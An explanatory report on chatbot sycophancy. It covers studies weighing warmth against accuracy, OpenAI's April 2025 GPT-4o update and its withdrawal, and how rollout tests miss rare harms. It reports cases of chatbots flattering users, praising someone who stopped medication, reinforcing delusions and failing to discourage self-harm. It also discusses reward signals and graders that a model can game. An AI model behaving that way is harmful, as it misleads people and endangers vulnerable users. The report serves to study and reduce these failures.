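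The critique also provides little evidence about sycophancy, because Shi and colleagues' Llama model had almost no room to get worse. Before any fine-tuning, it avoided the sycophantic answer on only 3.7% of the questions in their sycophancy test. For a chatbot like the baker's, the most important result is the extra errors when a user is sad or mistaken. The experiment behind that result still needs to be repeated with unchanged replies as the comparison.

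Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why warmth might make models more agreeable. Models could learn the link from human writing, or from the training developers give them afterwards (post-training), if people who rate replies reward warmth over correctness. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from base models, which have only learned from text, to the released products. Base models seldom dropped an answer because a user objected, but every post-trained version did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

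So this form of giving way seems to begin with post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. That is encouraging for a company, because it controls post-training and can't change how polite people have been in the past. But Yao and colleagues also found a form of sycophancy with a different origin, so a better post-training method might remove only part of the problem.

### Asking for both at once

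A simple way to make a chatbot warm without adding errors is to ask for warmth only where it is useful. When Shi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to be warm everywhere, its general knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%, and its mathematics got steadily worse as they asked for more warmth. Prompting it to be warm about emotional content and direct about factual content avoided nearly all of this loss. The effects of prompting for warmth are less predictable with other models. Prompting Llama to be warm everywhere halved its medical reasoning score but greatly improved its mathematics, perhaps because the prompt's detailed instructions helped it to reason.

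Shi and colleagues then tried to build the distinction into the models. They collected 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions and wrote two sets of replies. One set was warm throughout. In the other, the tone depended on the situation: direct for mathematics and law, firm for users seeking agreement, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

Even the uniformly warm replies now did little damage to factual knowledge. Scores on the three tests in the table above moved by no more than 3 points in any model. But all three models became less honest on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Their scores fell by 9 to 23 points. The models with varied tones all did better than their warm counterparts, though two of the three were still less honest than before fine-tuning.

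The models retained their factual knowledge but more often gave answers that contradicted it. This is close to the baker's problem, where the danger is that the model detects the flaw in the plan but endorses it anyway. The experiment's design favoured fine-tuning, because the examples came from the training portions of datasets related to the tests. It also had no version with neutral replies, so it can't show how much of the loss of honesty was due to warmth.

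None of this reduced sycophancy much. The varied tones raised Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, so it still sided with the user on about nine questions out of ten. In a small trial, rewarding a model mainly for empathy made it more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and staying honest. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers have to target agreement-seeking explicitly, because adjusting the tone doesn't remove it.

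These were small or older models. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in longer conversations. In each of 500 scenarios, a separate model plays a user who sends five messages and keeps pushing for the answer they want. For example, the user might be a team leader who insists that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A good reply acknowledges the leader's frustration but still maintains that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent.

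An automated judge scores sycophancy and the treatment of the user's feelings separately. A model fails on feelings if it ignores what the user has disclosed, distorts it, or overrides a decision that belongs to the user. These are called failures of support here. Separate scoring matters because a dismissive reply would pass a test that only counted sycophancy.

Under an ordinary system prompt, the models failed between 26% and 64% of the sycophancy scenarios, but most of them rarely failed on support. A model does not have to be cold to be frank. The least sycophantic, xAI's Grok 4.6, failed 26.2% of the sycophancy scenarios and 26.4% of those on support. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was almost as resistant to sycophancy, failing 27.4%, but failed only 0.9% on support.

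Pulipaka and colleagues also compared an ordinary prompt, an instruction to put accuracy first, and an instruction to take a firm position with proportionate warmth. Two of the models show the pattern.

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy failures | Gemini 3.8 Flash: support failures | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy failures | GPT-6 Astra: support failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
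| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Asking Gemini for accuracy alone nearly eliminated its sycophancy, but the model then failed to support four in ten users. Asking for both accuracy and warmth removed more than half of the sycophancy without that loss of support. The combined prompt also cut sycophancy by about half in GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On all four models, the accuracy prompt produced less sycophancy than the combined one, by 5 to 18 points. A company can therefore greatly reduce sycophancy by changing the prompt, but trying to remove the rest brings back the conflict with warmth.

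The accuracy prompt didn't make the models stubborn about evidence. The judge found no run, with either the ordinary or the accuracy prompt, in which a model refused to change its view after the user had supplied good new evidence. The accuracy prompt did change how easily the models gave in when users insisted, which was their most common failure under the ordinary prompt.

The failure rates are higher than a typical user would see, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidate versions of each scenario and preferred one that a DeepSeek model had already failed. They also adjusted the combined prompt by hand to suit their own scoring rules, so its success might not carry over to other conversations. The improvements are still hard to dismiss, because they are much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

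Timing also matters when comparing these results with earlier ones. In *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophancy failures the judge cited came after the model's first reply. Ibrahim and colleagues asked each question in a single message, as many standard tests do. A warm model that passes a single-message test may still give in when the baker replies that he expected more support.

### What companies have measured

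OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy until it withdrew the April 2025 update. Its best-known figures since then compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article from October 2026, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in OpenAI's targeted tests. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The article describes OpenAI's current aim as a chatbot that contradicts users where necessary and remains empathetic, but these figures are for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

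They show that a company can greatly reduce sycophancy in a popular product, but not that it can keep the warmth, because they don't measure warmth. Two months later, Turley complained that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, which suggests that GPT-5 had lost something people valued. That may have been partly friendliness that OpenAI could restore and partly the flattery itself.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a more detailed account of where sycophancy occurs. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, removed repeat users, and used an automated system to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The system then checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

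Claude behaved sycophantically in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of requests for guidance, so at these rates they accounted for about a third of sycophantic conversations. Claude often agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

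Pressure from users seems to have contributed to Claude's sycophancy. People objected to Claude's view in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where someone pushed back and 9% of those where nobody did. Anthropic thinks training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when a user objects and the other person isn't there to reply. Yao and colleagues found the same weakness in post-trained models, and Pulipaka and colleagues found it in longer conversations.

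For its next models, Anthropic created artificial conversations about relationships in which users pushed back, for example by criticising Claude's first assessment or flooding it with one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The training therefore targeted the substance of replies under pressure, which Shi and colleagues' changes of tone had mostly not affected.

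Anthropic tested the result by having the new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell across personal guidance as a whole. In one conversation, a user asked whether some text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An earlier model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

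That reply is both frank and attentive, as a chatbot's replies would be if warmth were separated from inaccuracy. But Anthropic didn't report whether users found the new models as warm as the old ones. It also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, since many other things changed between the models. The halved rate was measured in conversations that had already gone wrong, so the 25% rate in ordinary relationship conversations hasn't necessarily fallen to 12.5%.

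The spread to other subjects is encouraging, because a company can't write training examples for every decision a user might face. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report a similar spread at OpenAI. They rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and behaviour also improved on subjects the training hadn't covered. The improvements persisted when testers tried to undo them. This finding is about good behaviour in general, so it makes Anthropic's result more plausible but doesn't show what happens to warmth.

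Results from outside the companies are less favourable. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models almost never invented references. Three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with the user. A company can reduce sycophancy from one of its models to the next while it increases across the field, so the two findings are compatible. But they suggest that sycophancy won't fade simply because models become more capable.

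### How far separation has got

The case that a chatbot can be made warm without becoming less accurate is strongest for factual questions. GPT-4o seems to have lost far less accuracy than Qwen-32b after the same crude warmth training, and GPT-4o-mini kept almost all of its accuracy when prompted to use warmth only for emotional content. If a capable model starts getting medical facts wrong after its personality is changed, the company should treat this as a defect it can probably fix. It should test the model with sad and mistaken users before concluding that the defect is fixed.

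Companies can make a chatbot much less sycophantic about users' disputes with friends, partners and colleagues without making it less warm, but nobody has shown that they can eliminate the sycophancy. In *FIGS*, sycophancy was most common in scenarios about family and friends and least common in those about science and technology, which fits the high rate that Anthropic found for relationships. In these conversations, the model has only one person's account and nothing to check it against. It can still decline to judge someone it hasn't heard from, and the combined prompt and Anthropic's retraining both seem to have made models better at this.

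Plans like the baker's are harder to assess. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice, but their main tests all used questions with known answers. Anthropic's grader measures whether Claude pushed back, but not whether the pushback was right, so a model could score well by objecting to good plans as well as bad ones. To know whether the baker got better advice, a company would have to find out what he did next and how it turned out, and neither Anthropic nor Pulipaka and colleagues followed users that far. *FIGS* also doesn't cover conversations that continue over many weeks, where attachment has time to grow.

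Part of a chatbot's appeal is that it agrees with users, and better training also can't preserve that part. Cheng and colleagues found that participants gave higher ratings to replies that took their side. The baker may appreciate a chatbot that understands his hopes and offers to go through his accounts, and still prefer one that tells him to apply for the loan. Even a company that removes all the sycophancy and keeps all the warmth should therefore expect some users to like the new model less, and their disappointment wouldn't prove that the model had become cold.

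## Why did OpenAI release its April 2025 update, and why did it withdraw it?

Users' enthusiasm for a new model can mislead a company. In April 2025 OpenAI relied on that enthusiasm and released an update to GPT-4o, although some of its testers had doubts. It began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI published two post-mortems, a short one straight after the withdrawal and a longer one on 2 May. A *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries followed in November. OpenAI explains the training in more detail, while the newspaper covers more fully who objected and what happened to users. The accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem.

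### What changed in training

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its second post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

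OpenAI often tests small adjustments to training separately and then combines them. Each test can be accurate and still miss a problem that the adjustments cause only together. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores the frank reply to the baker 0.20 higher than the flattering one, and three changes each shift the scores by 0.08 towards flattery. With any one change, the frank reply still leads by 0.12, so training still favours it. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.04. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

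The new ratings signal is unlikely to be the whole cause. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of replies, and the previous version, from March, was sycophantic too, though it presumably lacked the signal that OpenAI added in April. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects".

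### Why the testers' doubts didn't stop the launch

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes. The company A/B tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI also reported good A/B results, and said that its offline evaluations generally looked good, especially those that tested behaviour.

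The A/B test was less reassuring than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then used what users liked again to choose among the candidates. If users' ratings favoured flattery, the test would favour it too, and picking the most popular candidate would tend to pick one of the more flattering ones.

The vibe check was a more independent test. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the *Times* that the team thought HH felt off. HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy problem.

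In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers had found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be literally true if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but the formal test results included only concerns about tone.

The difference affects how reasonable the launch looks, because it is easier to justify overruling a vague unease about style than a specific complaint about behaviour that OpenAI's own Model Spec prohibits. The *Times* had several employees as sources, although they were recalling events from months before and some feared losing their jobs if named. OpenAI wrote its account within days of the rollback but had its reputation to protect. It conceded that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", which makes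 the newspaper's account easier to believe.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to weigh against the A/B results. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not made that work part of the release process. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI said it had to choose whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the signals from users were positive.

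### From rollout to rollback

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's second post-mortem. Posts by its chief executive, Sam Altman, add some detail, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) and Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing HH. | OpenAI |
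| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the rollout. Altman announces that the update has improved the model's "intelligence and personality". | OpenAI; Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Saturday 26 April | A news article reports Altman's admission that the model "glazes too much" (flatters too much) and his promise of a fix. | The Decoder |
| Sunday 27 April | The company decides to withdraw HH. Late that night it changes the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. | Hill and Valentino-DeVries; OpenAI |
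| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours because it has to keep the service stable. | OpenAI |
| Tuesday 29 April | Altman says the rollback is complete for free users, and hopes to finish it for paying users that day. | Neowin |

OpenAI withdrew the update because users objected publicly. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Other examples were more worrying. According to Georgetown Law, when a user reported having stopped medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, the chatbot replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger to someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked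 for them.

People wrote some of these prompts to provoke a bad reply, so the examples can't show how often ordinary users received one. But they made the flaw obvious, which the A/B test had not. One likely reason is that people in an A/B test see only their own conversations. Someone whose essay ChatGPT calls brilliant may be pleased until they see on social media that it praises other people's work just as highly. OpenAI later wrote that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

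### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which its first post-mortem described as having "more balanced behavior". But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the *Times* reports that these included GG. GG was less sycophantic than the version OpenAI withdrew, whose flattery had become a public embarrassment. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

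OpenAI adjusted the restored model's system prompt, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for GPT-5. This was a shallower fix than retraining. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no further change to GPT-4o's manner before GPT-5 replaced it as the default on 7 August. If the notes are complete, hundreds of millions of people used a version of GG for another 100 days.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT itself. Another AI model played users with conspiracy theories, symptoms of mania or psychosis, or pseudoscientific ideas, in 14 scenarios of 20 messages each. Two research assistants graded every reply for sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice. Weighted by severity, GPT-4o showed three times as much of this behaviour as GPT-5, though GPT-5 was still sycophantic and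 rarely pushed back.

The GPT-4o that Kirgis and colleagues tested was probably GG with its altered prompt, but companies can change a model without announcing it. When they tested GPT-4o through the API, the connection software developers use, it behaved nearly twice as badly as in ChatGPT. Outsiders who test only through the API can therefore misjudge what the public is using.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In some of the conversations they describe, ChatGPT clearly encouraged a false belief. For example, it told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

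That makes it plausible that the chatbot contributed to some crises, but the count can't show how many it caused. With hundreds of millions of users, some people will have a crisis while using ChatGPT whatever it tells them, and people who are becoming ill may use it more. The newspaper had no comparison group and didn't divide the cases by model version. HH was public for only about five days, so it can't explain harm that the article describes as lasting throughout the spring and summer. The count could also be far too low, because reporters could count only the people whose stories reached them. At the time, OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

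OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 out of 800 million. That figure doesn't settle the question either, because it includes people with symptoms from any cause and dates from after the release of GPT-5.

### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

OpenAI's second post-mortem promised changes to how the company approves and announces updates. Its later publications give some evidence of what it did.

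| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launches | OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives sycophancy scores from offline evaluations and early A/B tests. |
| Let problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination block a launch, even without exact measurements | The system card gives no score at which sycophancy would have stopped the release. |
| Improve offline evaluations | OpenAI added emotional reliance and further mental health emergencies to its standard tests in October 2025. |
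| Offer some updates first to volunteers, in an "alpha" phase | OpenAI's release notes up to May 2026 don't mention one. |
| Announce even subtle changes and explain known limitations | The same notes announce small changes in tone, but list limitations only occasionally. |

The sycophancy test is the clearest success. OpenAI changed the model as well as the checks, using a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. That could have inflated the offline result, because a model can learn to score well with a particular grader without improving much elsewhere. But Kirgis and colleagues also found GPT-5 much less sycophantic in a comparison that used human graders and different conversations.

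Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has ever blocked a launch because of a model's personality, since a company has little reason to publicise a version it never released. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. This shows that OpenAI was willing to act on problems it found after release, but it was again responding to a metric rather than a tester's judgment.

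In March 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", which suggests that the personality check still missed some problems. Such phrasing is much milder than praising someone for stopping medication, but it is a way of keeping a conversation going, which was one of Model Behavior's objections to HH. It had reached users nearly a year after OpenAI promised to treat such problems as launch-blocking.

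The gap was bigger on the new mental health tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with an October update. In difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, the August version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 50% of cases and the October version in 97%. For psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the figures were 27% and 92%. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, so the failure rates in ordinary use would be far lower. Still, the August version had done well on the new sycophancy test, and OpenAI had no standard tests for these related problems when it released that version.

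The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted this kind of failure in May 2025. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he argued that OpenAI tests for particular problems it already knows about, and that it needed to test for everything in the Model Spec that a model might get wrong. He also pointed out that OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but had not promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

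### Was the launch a reasonable decision?

OpenAI had several warnings before it released HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked senior staff to look into it. OpenAI had also already written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

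OpenAI could easily have checked for sycophancy by running HH and GG on the same few hundred prompts and having staff compare the replies. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions that OpenAI could have used. By 30 April, six days after the rollout began, an outside researcher had published a new test in *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025).

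It is less certain what a sycophancy test would have found. Adler raised this question in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, although he thought OpenAI should certainly have had such a test. The public benchmark *Syco-bench* measures four forms of sycophancy, including siding with the user in an argument and playing along with delusions. Models' scores on the four are only weakly related, so a model could pass one test and fail another. The public noticed HH's flattery within days, so a direct comparison with GG would probably have revealed the difference. But if OpenAI had only required a new version to be no worse than the current one, GG's level of sycophancy would have become the standard.

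OpenAI had a reasonable case for launching. Some testers had misgivings they may not have been able to explain, but the product's intended users seemed to like the update. Staff can be wrong about what other people want, and a company that always followed its staff's taste would impose that taste on 500 million people. HH also seemed to improve problem-solving and memory, and OpenAI could reverse the update within about a day if it went wrong.

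The argument for releasing the update is weaker than it looks. The testers' job was to catch what the A/B test might miss, so a good A/B result was a poor reason to overrule them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake in OpenAI's account was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' "vibe checks". Rolling back an update also doesn't undo what users did while it was live. If HH had encouraged the baker to sign for his loan on the Saturday, Monday's rollback would not have cancelled the loan.

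Mowshowitz proposed giving the expert testers a veto. If they collectively thought something was off, the company would have to find out why and persuade them before launching. This would sometimes delay a good update over a matter of taste. But a delay of a few days to read transcripts and run a public test would have done users little harm, since they already had a working chatbot. OpenAI concluded that launching had been "the wrong call".

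Nobody outside OpenAI knows who authorised the release. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025, and also asked what scores the update had needed to pass. The answers may be in the records on sycophancy that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

If OpenAI had listened to its testers, users would have avoided several days of HH but continued to use GG. The testers were comparing HH, the new version, with GG, the one people already had, and nobody had to approve GG again. To protect users from GG, OpenAI would have had to apply its new standard to the model already in use, and accept weaker maths and coding while it retrained the model.

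## What can a staged rollout detect before everyone is exposed?

A company that has doubts about an update can release it to a few people first and extend it only if nothing goes wrong. This staged rollout limits how many people a bad update reaches. It works well for detecting common, immediate failures, such as crashes or garbled replies. But when a behaviour users like also causes harm, the harm is usually rare and may take weeks to develop, while the appeal is visible on the first day.

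### From staff to everyone

Companies vary the details, but a full sequence has four stages.

| Stage | Who gets the update | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Obvious faults, or a manner that experienced testers dislike | How the model treats people unlike the staff |
| Opt-in testing | Volunteers who know they have a trial version | Detailed complaints | Effects on people who would never volunteer |
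| Small random group | Perhaps 1% of users, compared with a similar group on the old version | Differences in ratings, use and common errors | Rare or slow harm |
| Growing percentages | Perhaps 5%, then 20%, then 50% | Less common faults | Harm that takes longer to appear than the gap between stages |

The random group gives the fairest comparison, because chance alone decides who gets the new version.

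In an early example of staging, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four steps over nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Each step made a larger model available to anyone, instead of giving the same model to more people.

Recent releases have moved through the stages quickly. According to the *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI began giving GPT-6 to paying customers on 7 October 2026 and to free users the next day. A month earlier, it had released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned wider access within days. A few days or less is long enough to notice an outage, but not to find out whether people are becoming dependent. OpenAI's notes mention no stages for two changes to the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, which it made more conversational in January 2026 and more "measured and grounded" in February.

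xAI took two weeks over Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a "silent rollout" in November 2025, during which the company sent a growing share of its traffic to early versions of the model. In blind comparisons on live traffic, the new model beat the old one 64.78% of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also covers an offline test of sycophancy. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the score on this test rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering. So the only live result xAI published showed that people liked the model, and the warning came from a test that involved no users.

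Before the first stage begins, a company should decide what results would make it stop the rollout, because a team that has already seen good ratings will be tempted to explain away a bad sign. It should also set its statistical threshold in advance, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a team checks a harmless update ten times during a rollout and treats any difference that passes the usual 5% test as real, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of about 1% at each check brings the overall chance back down to 5%. Repeated checks can also wrongly favour a launch, since a team that keeps checking until it sees a good result will sometimes find an improvement that isn't there.

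### How common is the harm?

To plan a test, a company needs to know roughly how often the harm occurs. OpenAI published the best-known estimates in October 2025. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or 1.2 million of 800 million people, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The two groups overlap somewhat. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01% of messages, and signs of attachment in about 0.03%.

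OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs it was looking for and had outside clinicians review them. Its safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved, because small errors have a large effect on estimates of something so rare.

Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other messages, it adds about 100 false alarms. It would flag about 190 messages in total, nearly twice the true number, and more than half of those flags would be wrong. A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in trouble.

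Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That range estimates how many people might be vulnerable, while OpenAI counted people whose messages showed signs in one week, so both could be right. The weekly count leaves out people whose messages never reveal any signs, and it would understate how many people are affected over a year if different people show signs in different weeks.

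### Why the liking shows before the harm

As an invented example, suppose an update raises the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.09%. Across 800 million users, that is 160,000 more people a week. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's "power") and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of users in each group is:

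n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the old and new versions, and 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and 80%. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of users needed.

| What the company is trying to detect | Old version | New version | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rise in approval | 50% | 51% | 39,000 |
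| A rise in signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.09% | 314,000 |
| The same rise, if half the old version's flags were false alarms | 0.07% | 0.08% | 1,180,000 |

A team that sized its test to measure approval would expect about 27 people with signs of distress in one group and 35 in the other. It would have about a one in six chance of distinguishing this difference from luck. If it reported "no significant increase in distress", the statement would be true but would provide very little evidence that distress hadn't risen. The last row assumes that false alarms stay constant while real cases rise in proportion, which halves the measured increase.

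OpenAI can easily find 314,000 people for each group, since that is about 0.04% of its 800 million users. A company with half a million users could not fill two groups even if it included all of them. Sample size is therefore a poor excuse for the largest companies to miss a harm of this kind, since they have enough users to detect it if they count it and wait for the result.

Averages make rare harms harder to detect. If an update lowers the well-being of one user in a thousand by 20 points on a 100-point scale and raises everyone else's by 0.1, average well-being goes up by 0.08 points. To see the harm, the company has to count the people whose scores fell sharply.

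### What more users can't fix

A one-day test on a million people measures that day's effects precisely, but it would miss effects that take weeks to appear. In the steering-vector trials, Kirk and colleagues found that a single conversation with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on people's desire for AI companionship a month later, while four weeks of daily conversations raised that desire by about six points out of 100. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access.

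Models can also behave worse as a conversation gets longer. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model wrote the next reply at successive points in the history, and another model judged it. When 350 earlier messages from the same conversation were included, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The judge agreed with human labels only about 78% of the time, but that is unlikely to explain a rise caused by adding earlier messages. Longer histories had no clear effect on sycophancy, so a company that tested long conversations only for sycophancy could miss the more dangerous rise in failures to discourage self-harm.

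An A/B test may even count such conversations as a success. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations in which the chatbot used certain tactics were twice as long as those without them. The tactics may not have caused the length, since a long conversation gives a chatbot more chances to use them. Either way, a team that judges versions by time spent would favour the one with more of these conversations.

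Memory adds a further delay, because a chatbot has to learn about a user before it can adapt to them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from 38 American students. They asked five models for personal advice with and without a profile drawn from each student's conversations. The profile increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference to GPT 5.1. *PersistBench* (2026) found that switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models it tested, though the models still failed about 30% of the time. Both studies measured only the models' replies. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model access to earlier chats had no effect on users' emotional or social health. The GPT 5.1 result suggests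 that developers can prevent the extra agreement, but a company can't tell whether it has done so if it tests only new accounts.

Opt-in testing has a different weakness. Volunteers who know that a model is on trial will probably be more suspicious of its praise than someone who relies on it late at night. Recruiting more volunteers would make the results more precise, but only for the people least likely to be harmed.

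The company never learns about some outcomes. If the baker comes back the next morning to ask about shop fittings, the test records a satisfied returning user but not the loan.

### Tests that look further

A company can detect some problems before any user gets the update. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes replaying old ChatGPT conversations with a new model. The company removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write its own, and counts how often the new reply is bad. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked the method against what happened after four GPT-5-series releases, using about 1.3 million conversations.

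When a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replaying was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It also underestimated the rate of one behaviour by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the true rate was 35.2. The rise from 0.07% to 0.09% in the invented example is a factor of 1.3, which is less than the method's typical error.

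OpenAI says that replaying users' chats can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about one message in 10,000, so if a model answered one in twenty of those badly, the bad replies would be at that limit, about one in 200,000 messages. The method also generates only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user would change over the following weeks. It also leaves out people who don't let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models.

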